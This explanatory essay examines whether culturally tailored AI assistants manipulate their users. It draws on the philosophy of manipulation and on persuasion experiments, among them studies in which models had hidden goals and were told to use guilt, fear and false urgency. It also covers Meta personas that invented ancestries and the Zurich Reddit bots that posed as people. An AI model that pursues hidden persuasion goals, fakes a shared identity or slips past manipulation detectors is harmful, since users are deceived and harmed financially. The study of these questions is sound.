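Version 4 is manipulation under every definition. The dispute about version 3 is whether manipulation has to be hidden. Susser et al.'s definition requires it to be, which seems too narrow here. Concealing the commission makes the assistant's conduct worse, but the guilt affects Bikash in much the same way whether or not the commission is concealed.

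Version 2 is harder than it looks because the reminder is true and helps Bikash send money in time, but the provider may send it because customers transfer more before festivals. Deliberately choosing an effective day or tone can be manipulative, even though an app has to send its reminders on some day and in some tone. A defender could say that this necessity rules out manipulation, and people who defend nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, argue in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who is bound to bump into other passengers, but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. Likewise, an assistant has to have some tone, but its provider isn't entitled to pick the one that best weakens people's judgement. The reminder in version 2 gives Bikash a fact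 he can use, so it seems acceptable even if the provider profits from it.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is linked to features such as deceptiveness, pressure and interference with rational thought, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen similarly regards manipulation as a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary. In later work, Barnhill suggested that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. That is sensible advice for judging a chatbot, because concealing a commission and inflating a customer's guilt are separate faults, and a developer can correct one and leave the other in place.

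### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

So far, someone at the company might have written the assistant's words. Now suppose nobody wrote the line about what kind of son Bikash is. Instead, the company rewarded the model during training whenever a customer took a loan, and the model learned to produce such lines because they got customers to take loans.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target such as purchases or votes. It could easily settle on methods that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that the algorithm manipulates people, because manipulation requires no intention. Others, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, disagree because they think manipulation does require intention. For these three, someone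 must intend the influence to be hidden. Some philosophers take intermediate positions, saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense or have "manipulation-like" effects.

Even among people, manipulation requires less intention than it seems to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. If Joan can manipulate her relatives, the lack of a conscious plan does not show that a chatbot isn't manipulating its users. The comparison is limited, however, because Joan presumably has resentments that explain her generosity, and it is much less clear that a language model has anything similar.

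Klenk avoids the problem by looking at what an influence is for. He mentions websites that make it difficult to cancel a subscription. The design's function is to keep customers paying, and that explains the design even if no employee meant to trap anyone. The function of Bikash's assistant is similarly clear, because the company trained it to sell loans. A general-purpose chatbot's function is less clear, because developers train it for many purposes at once and its influence on a user may serve none of them.

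Another option is to call a system manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This is useful in practice because it identifies someone who can be held responsible. The loan company chose the reward, could have read the conversations and could have stopped the appeals to guilt. It makes little difference to Bikash who or what wrote the sentence, because his guilt and debt are the same either way.

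### Emotion, honour and duty

Counting only dry facts as rational persuasion is too strict a standard, both for cultural adaptation and for ordinary life. It would make many of the deepest cultural adaptations suspect. The Marshallese diabetes course, for example, would count as manipulation because it drew on faith and family feeling. In ordinary life, vivid pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell smokers nothing new. People who appeal to the Golden Rule ask others to imagine how an action would feel to its victim, and hardly anyone considers that underhand.

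Noggle's account allows for this. He imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling". It appeals to more than evidence, but it moves the listener closer to the right response. Barnhill makes the same point with two conversations between Janice and her father. In one, he makes her feel guilty about a holiday. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and he tells her repeatedly that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels very guilty in both, but only the embezzlement warrants that much guilt.

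The same appeal to duty may be manipulative in one conversation and proper in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is a problem for anyone who defines manipulation as bypassing reason. Once they accept that some appeals to emotion are reasonable, they still have to say which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

When a system appeals to a duty, it helps to ask whether the person has that duty and whether it supports the recommended action. Bikash may well have a duty to help his parents celebrate Dashain. But if the loan repayments come out of the money he sends home, his parents will receive 3,000 riyals now and 3,600 riyals less over the following year, leaving them 600 riyals worse off. The assistant's appeal to duty distracts him from this calculation, which a dutiful son would want to make.

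Appeals to honour need the same scrutiny. If Bikash's relatives really would think less of him for sending too little, he may want to consider their disapproval, and a friend could fairly mention it. An assistant that invents or exaggerates the disapproval misleads him about his situation. Even if the disapproval is real, bringing it up again and again until he gives in pressures him without telling him anything new.

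### Is autonomy a Western ideal?

One common argument against manipulation is that it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her life by her own reasons. Roessler and Susser consider this a deeper harm than any financial loss. But critics may object that the ideal comes from a particular culture that admires people who step back from their families and traditions and decide for themselves. Duties to parents are central to Confucian ethics, and according to the southern African idea of ubuntu, people become persons through other people. From such a standpoint, a man who lets his father settle a question about money may be deciding well.

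The objection has some force. An assistant would be wrong to treat every reference to a father's wishes as a sign of undue pressure, or to urge Bikash to think only of himself. Western philosophy contains a related criticism. Many philosophers explain why manipulation is wrong using Immanuel Kant's idea that we must treat people as rational agents, never as mere tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that Kant's picture of a rational agent seems very intellectual, and that following it too closely would make cold argument the only acceptable way to influence anyone.

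Relational accounts of autonomy keep autonomy as an ideal without treating people as solitary individuals. They are based on the observation that people learn to make choices through their relationships and often choose for the sake of those relationships. On such an account, Bikash can act autonomously when he gives something up for his parents, provided he does it for reasons he accepts.

A more direct reply is that respecting someone's reasoning means letting him see the facts and weigh them, whatever he cares about. A son who wants to do his duty needs to know whether the loan would help his parents. If the family decides together, they all need to know this, and hiding the commission misleads them all just as it would mislead Bikash alone. Respecting his reasoning doesn't require him to put himself first or decide by himself.

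Patricia Greenspan's account leaves even more room for cultural differences. She suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and those terms vary. Bikash's father may be entitled to remind him sharply of what he owes his family. A lender has no such right, even if it learns how Nepali fathers talk.

Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with what makes manipulation wrong in any culture. She argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false information makes a person less able to achieve her goals, even if the choice is still hers. The same is true of goals she shares with her family.

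These replies don't remove every conflict. Some families and communities hold that elders may withhold facts from a person for her own good. Anyone who insists that she be told them is taking a side, and should admit it.

### The disclosure test

If manipulation is hidden, a simple test is whether the influence would still work if someone explained it to the person. Alan Strudler expressed the underlying idea in 2005, describing manipulation as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain".

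In version 1, the provider could tell Bikash that the assistant uses Nepali because he will probably find it easier, and he would have no reason to stop reading. In version 2, it could admit that festival reminders also bring in more business, and he would still want to know how long a transfer takes. In version 4, if it told him that the assistant mentions his parents because guilt makes people more likely to take out loans, and that the company earns a commission on each one, he would probably close the app.

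Manipulative influence can pass this test. Janice knew exactly what her father was doing and cancelled her trip anyway. The recovering alcoholic also knew her rival's purpose. If the assistant in version 3 explained its method in full, Bikash might resent it and still feel guilty enough to borrow. The test improves if we ask whether he would accept the influence, not just whether it would still work, but a man who urgently needs money may accept almost anything.

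Harmless influence can also fail the test. A footballer's feint would not work if he announced it, yet he wrongs nobody, because misdirection is part of the game. Cohen points out that everyday tact often smooths over insecurity and awkwardness by means other than reasons, and he counts much of it as innocent manipulation. Tact often works less well when it is explained. If the assistant told Bikash that it addressed him respectfully because tests had shown that respect relaxes customers, the greeting would lose its charm. Cultural adaptation consists partly of such courtesies, so a strict disclosure test would rule out much ordinary politeness.

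The results are more informative if we ask which piece of information would stop the influence from working. If it is the commission or the true cost of the loan, Bikash needed to know it to decide, and the provider wronged him by leaving it out. If explaining the method would only make a polite phrase sound calculated, he wasn't missing anything relevant to his decision. Developers can test this by explaining the method to a sample of users and seeing what changes.

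### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose Bikash sees through version 4 and refuses the loan. He has lost no money, but the company has still tried to trick him. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that draws on several of these philosophers, distinguishes two kinds of harm that help describe this case. Process harm is the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, when a system tries to subvert the person's deliberation. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does, so it occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the change is bad for the person.

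Bikash suffers both harms if he takes the loan in version 4, but only the first if he refuses it. The patient who takes his medicine because a nurse flirts with him suffers no outcome harm and benefits from the medicine. Bad outcomes can also follow from a faultless process. An assistant might give Bikash accurate advice about when to exchange his money, and the rate might then move against him.

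Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm. They call it harmful *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Even if he is right to do so, an equally effective honest method would have been better. Baron, by contrast, holds that the presumption against manipulation sometimes disappears altogether, which would explain why nobody needs to apologise for a feint in football. Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad. But hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target, because that view would let a company manipulate people freely as long as it steered them towards something good for them.

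The distinction also affects what to look for. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. If 50,000 workers took the same loan and each lost 600 riyals, they would lose 30 million riyals between them. Akbulut and colleagues make the same general point, that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Developers can look for process harm before release by reading what a system writes, but to find outcome harm they have to study what people believe and do after talking to it.

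## Does cultural tailoring make AI more persuasive?

Version 3 of the money-transfer assistant appeals to Bikash's guilt, but reading it doesn't show whether the appeal makes him more likely to borrow. To find out, the provider would have to randomly assign customers to assistants with and without the appeal and compare how many borrow. Researchers have recently run large experiments on AI persuasion, but most varied what the AI knew about individual users or how it argued, rather than how well it fitted their culture.

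### Why a good fit might persuade, or backfire

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes a common theory of persuasion, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, in which people change their minds by two routes. They either think through the arguments (the central route) or rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility or their own feelings (the peripheral route). They are more likely to think the arguments through when the subject matters to them and they know enough to judge it.

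Cultural tailoring could persuade by either route. Advice about breadfruit concerns food that the Marshallese woman with diabetes cooks, so she has more reason to read it closely and can understand it more easily. A Marshallese name and the word "we" might instead lead her to trust the advice without examining it. A researcher who recorded only that she followed the diet could not tell whether she had examined the advice or simply trusted it.

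The two routes don't correspond exactly to rational persuasion and manipulation. Trusting a doctor because she is a doctor is peripheral but usually reasonable, and a person can think carefully about an argument that rests on a false premise.

Tailoring can also put people off. According to another theory, the Persuasion Knowledge Model, people who recognise a message as an attempt to persuade them may resist it or reinterpret it. Bikash might be pleased that an app knows about Dashain, but see its festive greeting as a sales technique once it offers him a loan. A wrong guess about someone's culture can also put them off.

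*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people learn that a chatbot has been adapting to them, though to their bodies rather than their culture. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of these, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupils, with instructions to adjust its tone. Participants rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the one without this data on a seven-point scale before they knew about the adaptation, and 0.33 points more persuasive after the researchers told them.

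Across all the conversations, participants' opinions moved further towards the chatbot's position when it had the data, and there was no clear evidence that knowing about the data changed this. Recognising a technique may therefore make people think less of the persuader without protecting them from the technique. However, the experiment was very small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so practice or tiredness might explain the lower ratings.

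*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) points out that targeted messages can only do better than general ones if groups respond differently to the same message, and some researchers dispute that they do. If Nepali and British customers both respond best to a clear statement of what a loan costs, tailoring the sales pitch to Nepali customers adds nothing beyond translation.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

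Akbulut and colleagues published the largest cross-country study of manipulation by an AI system in March 2026. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United States, the United Kingdom and India).

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal. In finance, they indicated how they would divide an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In health, they rated their preference between two fictional food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions.

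- With information cards, participants turned over written cards that favoured one side. They did not talk to an AI.
- With non-explicit steering, they had at least five exchanges with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- With explicit steering, the AI had the same sort of hidden goal, and its instructions told it to use specific manipulative techniques.

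Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Participants could then make a commitment in principle, by signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could also commit money from their bonus for taking part, by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen strategy or paying for a trial of the supplement. Participants believed that their own money was at stake until the researchers explained at the end that none of the transactions was real.

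The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Subject | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Flipped belief | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
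| Commitment in principle | Policy | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| | Finance | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| | Health | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Commitment of money | Policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| | Finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| | Health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI had by far its largest effect in finance. With explicit steering, the odds that a participant's belief would strengthen were 4.76 times those with cards (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21), and the odds of investing the bonus were 1.52 times as high. In policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. In health, the AI without explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73). With explicit steering, it flipped more beliefs about the supplements than the cards did, but neither version significantly affected participants'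 behavior.

One weakness of the comparison with cards is that conversations differ from cards in several ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that in finance, conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. The cards also varied in strength. Those in the health experiments appeared as reviews from a focus group and were unusually effective, so the AI was compared with a stronger baseline. Participants also found the AI less helpful and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

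### Do manipulative techniques work?

Comparing the two AI conditions is more informative about manipulation, because participants in both talked to the same model. Explicit steering did significantly better in only three of the twelve comparisons, all of which concerned beliefs rather than commitments or money.

The AI's instructions did affect its replies. Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the AI's replies with explicit steering and in 8.8% without it, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

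Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in the AI's direction when it had appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to do so when it had encouraged doubt about the people and institutions around them, or had set an in-group against an out-group and blamed the outsiders. That last technique is particularly relevant to cultural adaptation because information about a user's group also indicates who the outsiders are.

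These are correlations between what happened in a conversation and how it ended, so they don't show that guilt fails to persuade people like Bikash. Guilt may make participants resist, or an AI may resort to guilt because a participant is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct the results for the number of correlations they tested, and the language model that labelled the cues was much less reliable on borderline cases than on clear ones.

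*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between manipulative language and its effect. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Some of the chatbots had a hidden harmful incentive, such as promoting risky investments, while others had a hidden incentive to help the user or none at all. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by nearly 16 points on average. Harmful incentives roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

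The researchers then applied four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. Only one of the resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and it did so weakly (0.137). Shen and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the detectors. The detectors can still identify deceptive or unethical language, which is a different task from predicting its effect.

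Users may not notice when an AI has been instructed to manipulate them. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants rated the AI almost equally helpful whether or not it had such instructions (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5), though they rated it slightly less balanced when it did (3.50 compared with 3.70).

### What the differences between countries show

Akbulut and colleagues found a significant difference between at least two of the three countries for every outcome in every subject. India's results differed significantly from the American or British results in 22 of 24 comparisons. The American and British results were more alike, differing significantly in 5 of 12 comparisons.

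In the health and policy experiments, Indians were less likely than Americans and Britons to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to make commitments in principle and to commit money. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs about a policy and to donate. So a test that measured only beliefs would rank the countries differently from one that measured only donations.

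However, these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the people who only turned over cards. They show that participants in India responded differently to the whole procedure, but not whether the AI affected them more or less than the cards did.

The researchers also adapted the procedure slightly to make it realistic in each country. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers, while Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for health insurance and facial recognition by the police. The safe fund could gain about 12% in a good year in the Indian version, compared with 8% in the American and British versions. The bonuses in the policy experiments were $3, £3 or 180 rupees, and a donation may be easier or harder to make depending on what the money is worth to the person.

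Differences in topic can't fully explain the gap between countries, because the study lists only one set of supplements and India still stood out in health. But the participants in each country may have differed in age, income, experience with online surveys or willingness to please a researcher. Any of these could produce a gap that has little to do with culture.

Above all, the study does not test cultural tailoring. Everyone in India received the Indian materials, and everyone in Britain received the British ones. The study did not compare people in India who talked to an AI that appealed to Indian values with others there who heard the same case without that appeal. The results give developers a good reason to test a system in each country where they release it, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend, but they can't show whether adapting it to those countries would make it more persuasive.

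### Does personal tailoring add force?

Experiments on personalisation come closer to the question, because some of them compare tailored messages with general ones. Their results conflict.

In an early and influential paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT wrote to match people's psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unmatched messages. The paper reports four studies, made up of seven smaller ones, with 1,788 participants in total.

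In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no gain from political messages that a language model had tailored to people's demographic characteristics. Critics warned against reading too much into this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model with one prompting method, and they expected other experiments to find that personalisation could help.

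In a later, much larger test, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They tried three kinds of personalisation: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it into the prompt, fine-tuning models on conversations that included personal data, and using a second model trained on such data to pick the most promising reply. The data included age, gender, ideology and party. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

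Information had a much larger effect. In each conversation, the model received one of eight persuasion strategies. It moved opinions by 8.34 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.60 points when told to focus on facts and evidence. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

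Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans were, on average, almost equally persuasive (effect size 0.02). About 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. A statistical model that combined the type of AI, the subject and the format explained most of this variation, but the fit may be accidental because there were only twelve results. The researchers stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the average is also a poor guide to newer models.

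This meta-analysis, which people sometimes cite in arguments about tailoring, compares AI with humans, and only one of its twelve comparisons involved a personalised AI. That comparison came from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 debated people with and without personal information about them. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had this information. That result alone doesn't show that personalisation helped, because a model that beats humans with personal data might also beat them without it.

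### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree about personalisation partly because they tailor messages to different kinds of information. A psychological profile describes what a person is like, so an advertiser might emphasise safety to a cautious reader. Age, gender, political party and cultural cues such as a surname are much weaker clues to what will persuade someone.

How much personal data adds to persuasion also depends on what it is compared with. A short advertisement can't be adjusted to its reader's responses, so having information about her beforehand can make a real difference. In the conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues, even models without personal data could respond to what participants told them about their views, so the conversations were already somewhat tailored and a profile had less to add.

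Researchers also measure different outcomes. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes an experiment with 440 participants, repeated with 804, that used real political advertisements from Facebook. People rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it matched their openness to new experience. But people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. In the headset experiment, participants who knew about the hidden data rated the chatbot lower, but its effect on their opinions was not clearly different.

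Finally, the average effect in the British experiments was small, but it might have been larger for some people or topics. The participants discussed public issues, and many had presumably already heard arguments about them from people like themselves. Personal details could matter more in a private decision about a loan or an illness.

### How much might cultural fit add?

Of these studies, Tenzer and colleagues' experiment with Japanese e-mails comes closest to testing cultural fit itself. Its small gain in willingness to comply suggests that manners alone can have some effect. But readers only said how they would respond to fictional requests, and not every adapted translation kept the apparent facts the same.

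The British experiments also tested moral reframing, a strategy closer to deep cultural tailoring. It presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, for instance by defending environmental protection to a conservative as a way to keep the country pure. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models instructed to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than models given the basic instruction. One possible reason is that a reply built around values has less room for information. The models may also have misidentified the values or expressed them clumsily. The result is evidence against the idea that appeals to values are especially persuasive when an AI makes them, but it comes from one country and offers little evidence about appeals to a shared religion or to family duty.

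Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict how far each participant's belief would move, first from the conversation alone and then with a profile added that covered nationality, ethnicity, personality, moral values and more. The profile noticeably improved only one model's predictions. For GPT-4o, the correlation between predicted and real changes fell slightly, from 0.460 to 0.453. If a model can't use a profile to tell who will be persuaded, it may also struggle to use one to choose the best argument for each person. But a company with records of thousands of past conversations would have more information to use, as would a model that learned from the results.

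A direct test would keep the facts, length and number of arguments the same and vary only the cultural fit. Nepali customers might receive an offer that mentions Dashain, Christmas or no festival. If the Dashain and Christmas offers worked equally well, any gain over the offer with no festival would come from the festive tone rather than cultural fit. Researchers would need to test the effect of language separately, because customers may simply understand an offer better in their first language. None of the experiments described above isolates cultural fit in this way and measures its effect on beliefs or behaviour, so it remains uncertain how much cultural tailoring adds to persuasion. The evidence on personalisation makes a large average effect seem unlikely in political conversations, but the effect in other settings is still fairly uncertain.

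An AI system can also claim to belong to a group, as AI accounts did in a University of Zurich field experiment on Reddit. The studies of personalisation do not show how persuasive such a claim would be, because a model can use a person's profile without pretending to belong to the same group.

### Persuasion is not a measure of manipulation

Even if a good experiment found that an adapted assistant was more persuasive, the gain might come entirely from better understanding. If the woman with diabetes follows the advice in Marshallese because she finally understands it, the assistant has persuaded her by giving her reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it counts everyone who changed, whether the cause was a sound argument or a manipulative cue. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would also have to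 ask what participants now believed about the facts, and whether they would make the same choice after hearing what the system had left out.

If the experiment found no gain, the assistant in version 4 would still do process harm, and it could also do outcome harm even though the average effect is zero. Suppose an appeal to family duty persuades 10 customers in every 100 to take a loan they would otherwise have refused, and annoys another 10 into refusing a loan they would have taken. The company sells as many loans as before, but the first 10 customers are in debt because of the appeal.

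A system that relies on information and leaves culture alone can also be unsafe. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from their conversations and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. More than a third of the immediate persuasive effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. A lender could remove every mention of Dashain and a son's duty to his parents, give Bikash a long list of impressive figures about the loan, and mislead him more effectively than before.

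## May an AI speak as if it belonged to the user's community?

An assistant that explains a transfer fee to Bikash in Nepali has adapted its language. If it adds that it grew up in Pokhara and still misses home at Dashain, it has told him something false about itself, and he may trust its loan offer more because of it. Other phrases, such as a local greeting or the word "we", suggest a shared background without stating one. Three public cases from 2023 to 2025 show what people conclude from such claims and hints, and how those responsible defended them.

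### A mayor's cloned voice

At a press conference in October 2023 about New York City's plans for AI, a reporter asked Eric Adams, then the mayor, why a new city chatbot worked only in English when a quarter of New Yorkers are not proficient in it. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023), Adams replied that the city had started making automated phone calls "with my voice in many different languages". He added that people often stopped him in the street to say they hadn't known he spoke Mandarin.

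New York City used software from the company ElevenLabs to generate phone messages in a copy of Mayor Eric Adams's voice, for about $32,000, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Language Log's *More AI shenanigans*. The calls encouraged people to apply for city jobs or attend community events. StateScoop lists the languages as Spanish, Yiddish, Mandarin, Cantonese and Haitian Creole. The calls did not mention that AI had generated them or that Adams speaks only English, as Izaguirre (2023) reported in *Eric Adams’ revelation that he uses AI to speak in Mandarin*.

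A reporter at the press conference suggested that listeners would think the mayor knew all these languages. Adams called this a good question, but said the city had to weigh it against reaching people who had "historically been locked out" of its services. He had not told listeners that he didn't speak Mandarin, and he compared the calls to automated customer service, where people care only about getting an answer. The next day a journalist played him a fake recording, made in five minutes, of his voice praising the New York Post. Adams answered that people can use or abuse any tool, and that New Yorkers who find his voice comforting can now hear it in their own language (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023).

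Albert Fox Cahn, who ran the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York watchdog group, described the calls as deeply unethical and "a creepy vanity project", but agreed that the city needs announcements in all its residents' languages. These positions are compatible because the false impression came from the voice, not from the language that made the calls useful. A city employee who spoke Mandarin could have announced the same hiring event, or the city could have kept Adams's voice and said that a computer had translated his message.

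Most commenters on Language Log took the mayor's side. One asked how the calls differed in principle from a mayor reading a phonetic script. The main difference is that listeners can usually hear when someone is reading a script he doesn't understand, so they learn that he can't speak the language but made an effort anyway. If he read it well enough to pass for fluent, he would mislead them even without AI. Another commenter saw no intent to deceive, since Adams had talked openly about using AI. But he did that at a press conference, in English, after people had already complimented him on his Mandarin. By then he knew some listeners thought he spoke it, and he defended leaving the calls as they were.

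The false belief that Mayor Adams spoke their language hardly mattered to people deciding whether to go to a hiring event, because the event was real and he had approved the message. It could matter more to voters, because Mandarin and Yiddish take years to learn, and a politician who speaks one of them well has probably spent time with the people who use it, or at least cares about reaching them. However, the only evidence that listeners believed this is Adams's own story about people in the street, and nobody knows how many did.

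### Liv and Grandpa Brian

Adams was a real mayor with a real message, but in 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created 28 AI characters, some of which had invented families and ancestors. They attracted little attention until the end of 2024, when a Meta executive told the Financial Times that the company expected AI characters to exist on its platforms in much the same way as human accounts. Users then looked for them and found Liv, whose profile described her as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller".

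The columnist Karen Attiah questioned Liv by private message and published the exchange in The Washington Post as *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025). Liv said its name was Olivia Thompson and that it lived in suburban Chicago with a wife and two children. It said its father was African American, with family from Georgia, and its mother was of Irish and Polish descent. When Attiah asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's famous fried chicken and collard greens, although it had just described its mother as white.

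Liv gave other users different life stories, telling some that it was Ethiopian and Italian. It told the journalist Parker Molloy that it had grown up in an Italian American home and had picked up African American English from its wife and her friends. When Attiah asked about the discrepancy, Liv replied that its developers had given it tools for guessing a user's demographics from their language and choice of topic.

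That would be a serious admission from a company spokesperson, but it is very weak evidence from a chatbot. A language model asked to explain its own behaviour produces a plausible explanation, whether or not it has any information about how its developers built it. Liv also attributed its design to a "Dr. Rachel Kim", which Attiah rightly did not take as fact.

The conversations show that Liv's backstory varied between users, but not that it varied because of who the users were. If Liv's instructions contained little more than its short profile, the model would have had to make up the rest in each new conversation, and the results would have differed by chance. Attiah never told Liv that she was Black, though her questions about race and heritage could have served as cultural cues. To test whether such cues mattered, someone would have needed to start many conversations with Liv, vary only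 the cue, and count how often each backstory came up. The cause matters because a system that picks an ancestry to match the user's deceives each person in the way most likely to win their trust.

In *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (2025), CNN's Allison Morrow describes finding another of the characters, Grandpa Brian. It introduced itself as a retired African American entrepreneur, born in Harlem in 1938 to Caribbean immigrants. It claimed that its creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a charity called Seniors Share Wisdom and based its personality on them, including a real Brian who had since died. It also claimed that his daughter had advised Meta. The charity, the real Brian and his daughter did not exist. When questioned, the chatbot called its biography "entirely fictionalized", and then claimed that Meta had built it to earn advertising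 revenue through emotional manipulation. Newspapers widely quoted these statements, although they are no more reliable than the chatbot's original story.

Meta told CNN that the accounts were part of an early experiment and that it was removing them because a bug stopped people from blocking them. Meta did not answer Morrow's question about whether Brian's description of itself was credible.

Besides criticizing the false biography, Attiah called Liv "digital blackface", a term for the use of Black speech, images and stereotypes by people who are not Black. The greeting "spill the tea" and the menu of fried chicken would have been a caricature even if every user had known Liv was fictional. In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), she doubted that hiring more Black developers to make better Black bots was the answer, and said she would prefer humans.

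### The experiment on r/changemyview

Liv's profile showed that it was an AI, but researchers from the University of Zurich used accounts that appeared to belong to people when they posted comments written by language models on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. The forum has almost four million members, who invite strangers to argue against their opinions. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the forum's moderators revealed it that April. According to them, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

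The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, described their method and results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, a draft they later withdrew from public view. They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model also read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the community-aligned condition, a model fine-tuned on the forum's successful comments wrote the reply, so that it would match the members' style and unwritten rules. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament.

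Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. The table shows how often comments earned one, as reported in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2% to 3% |

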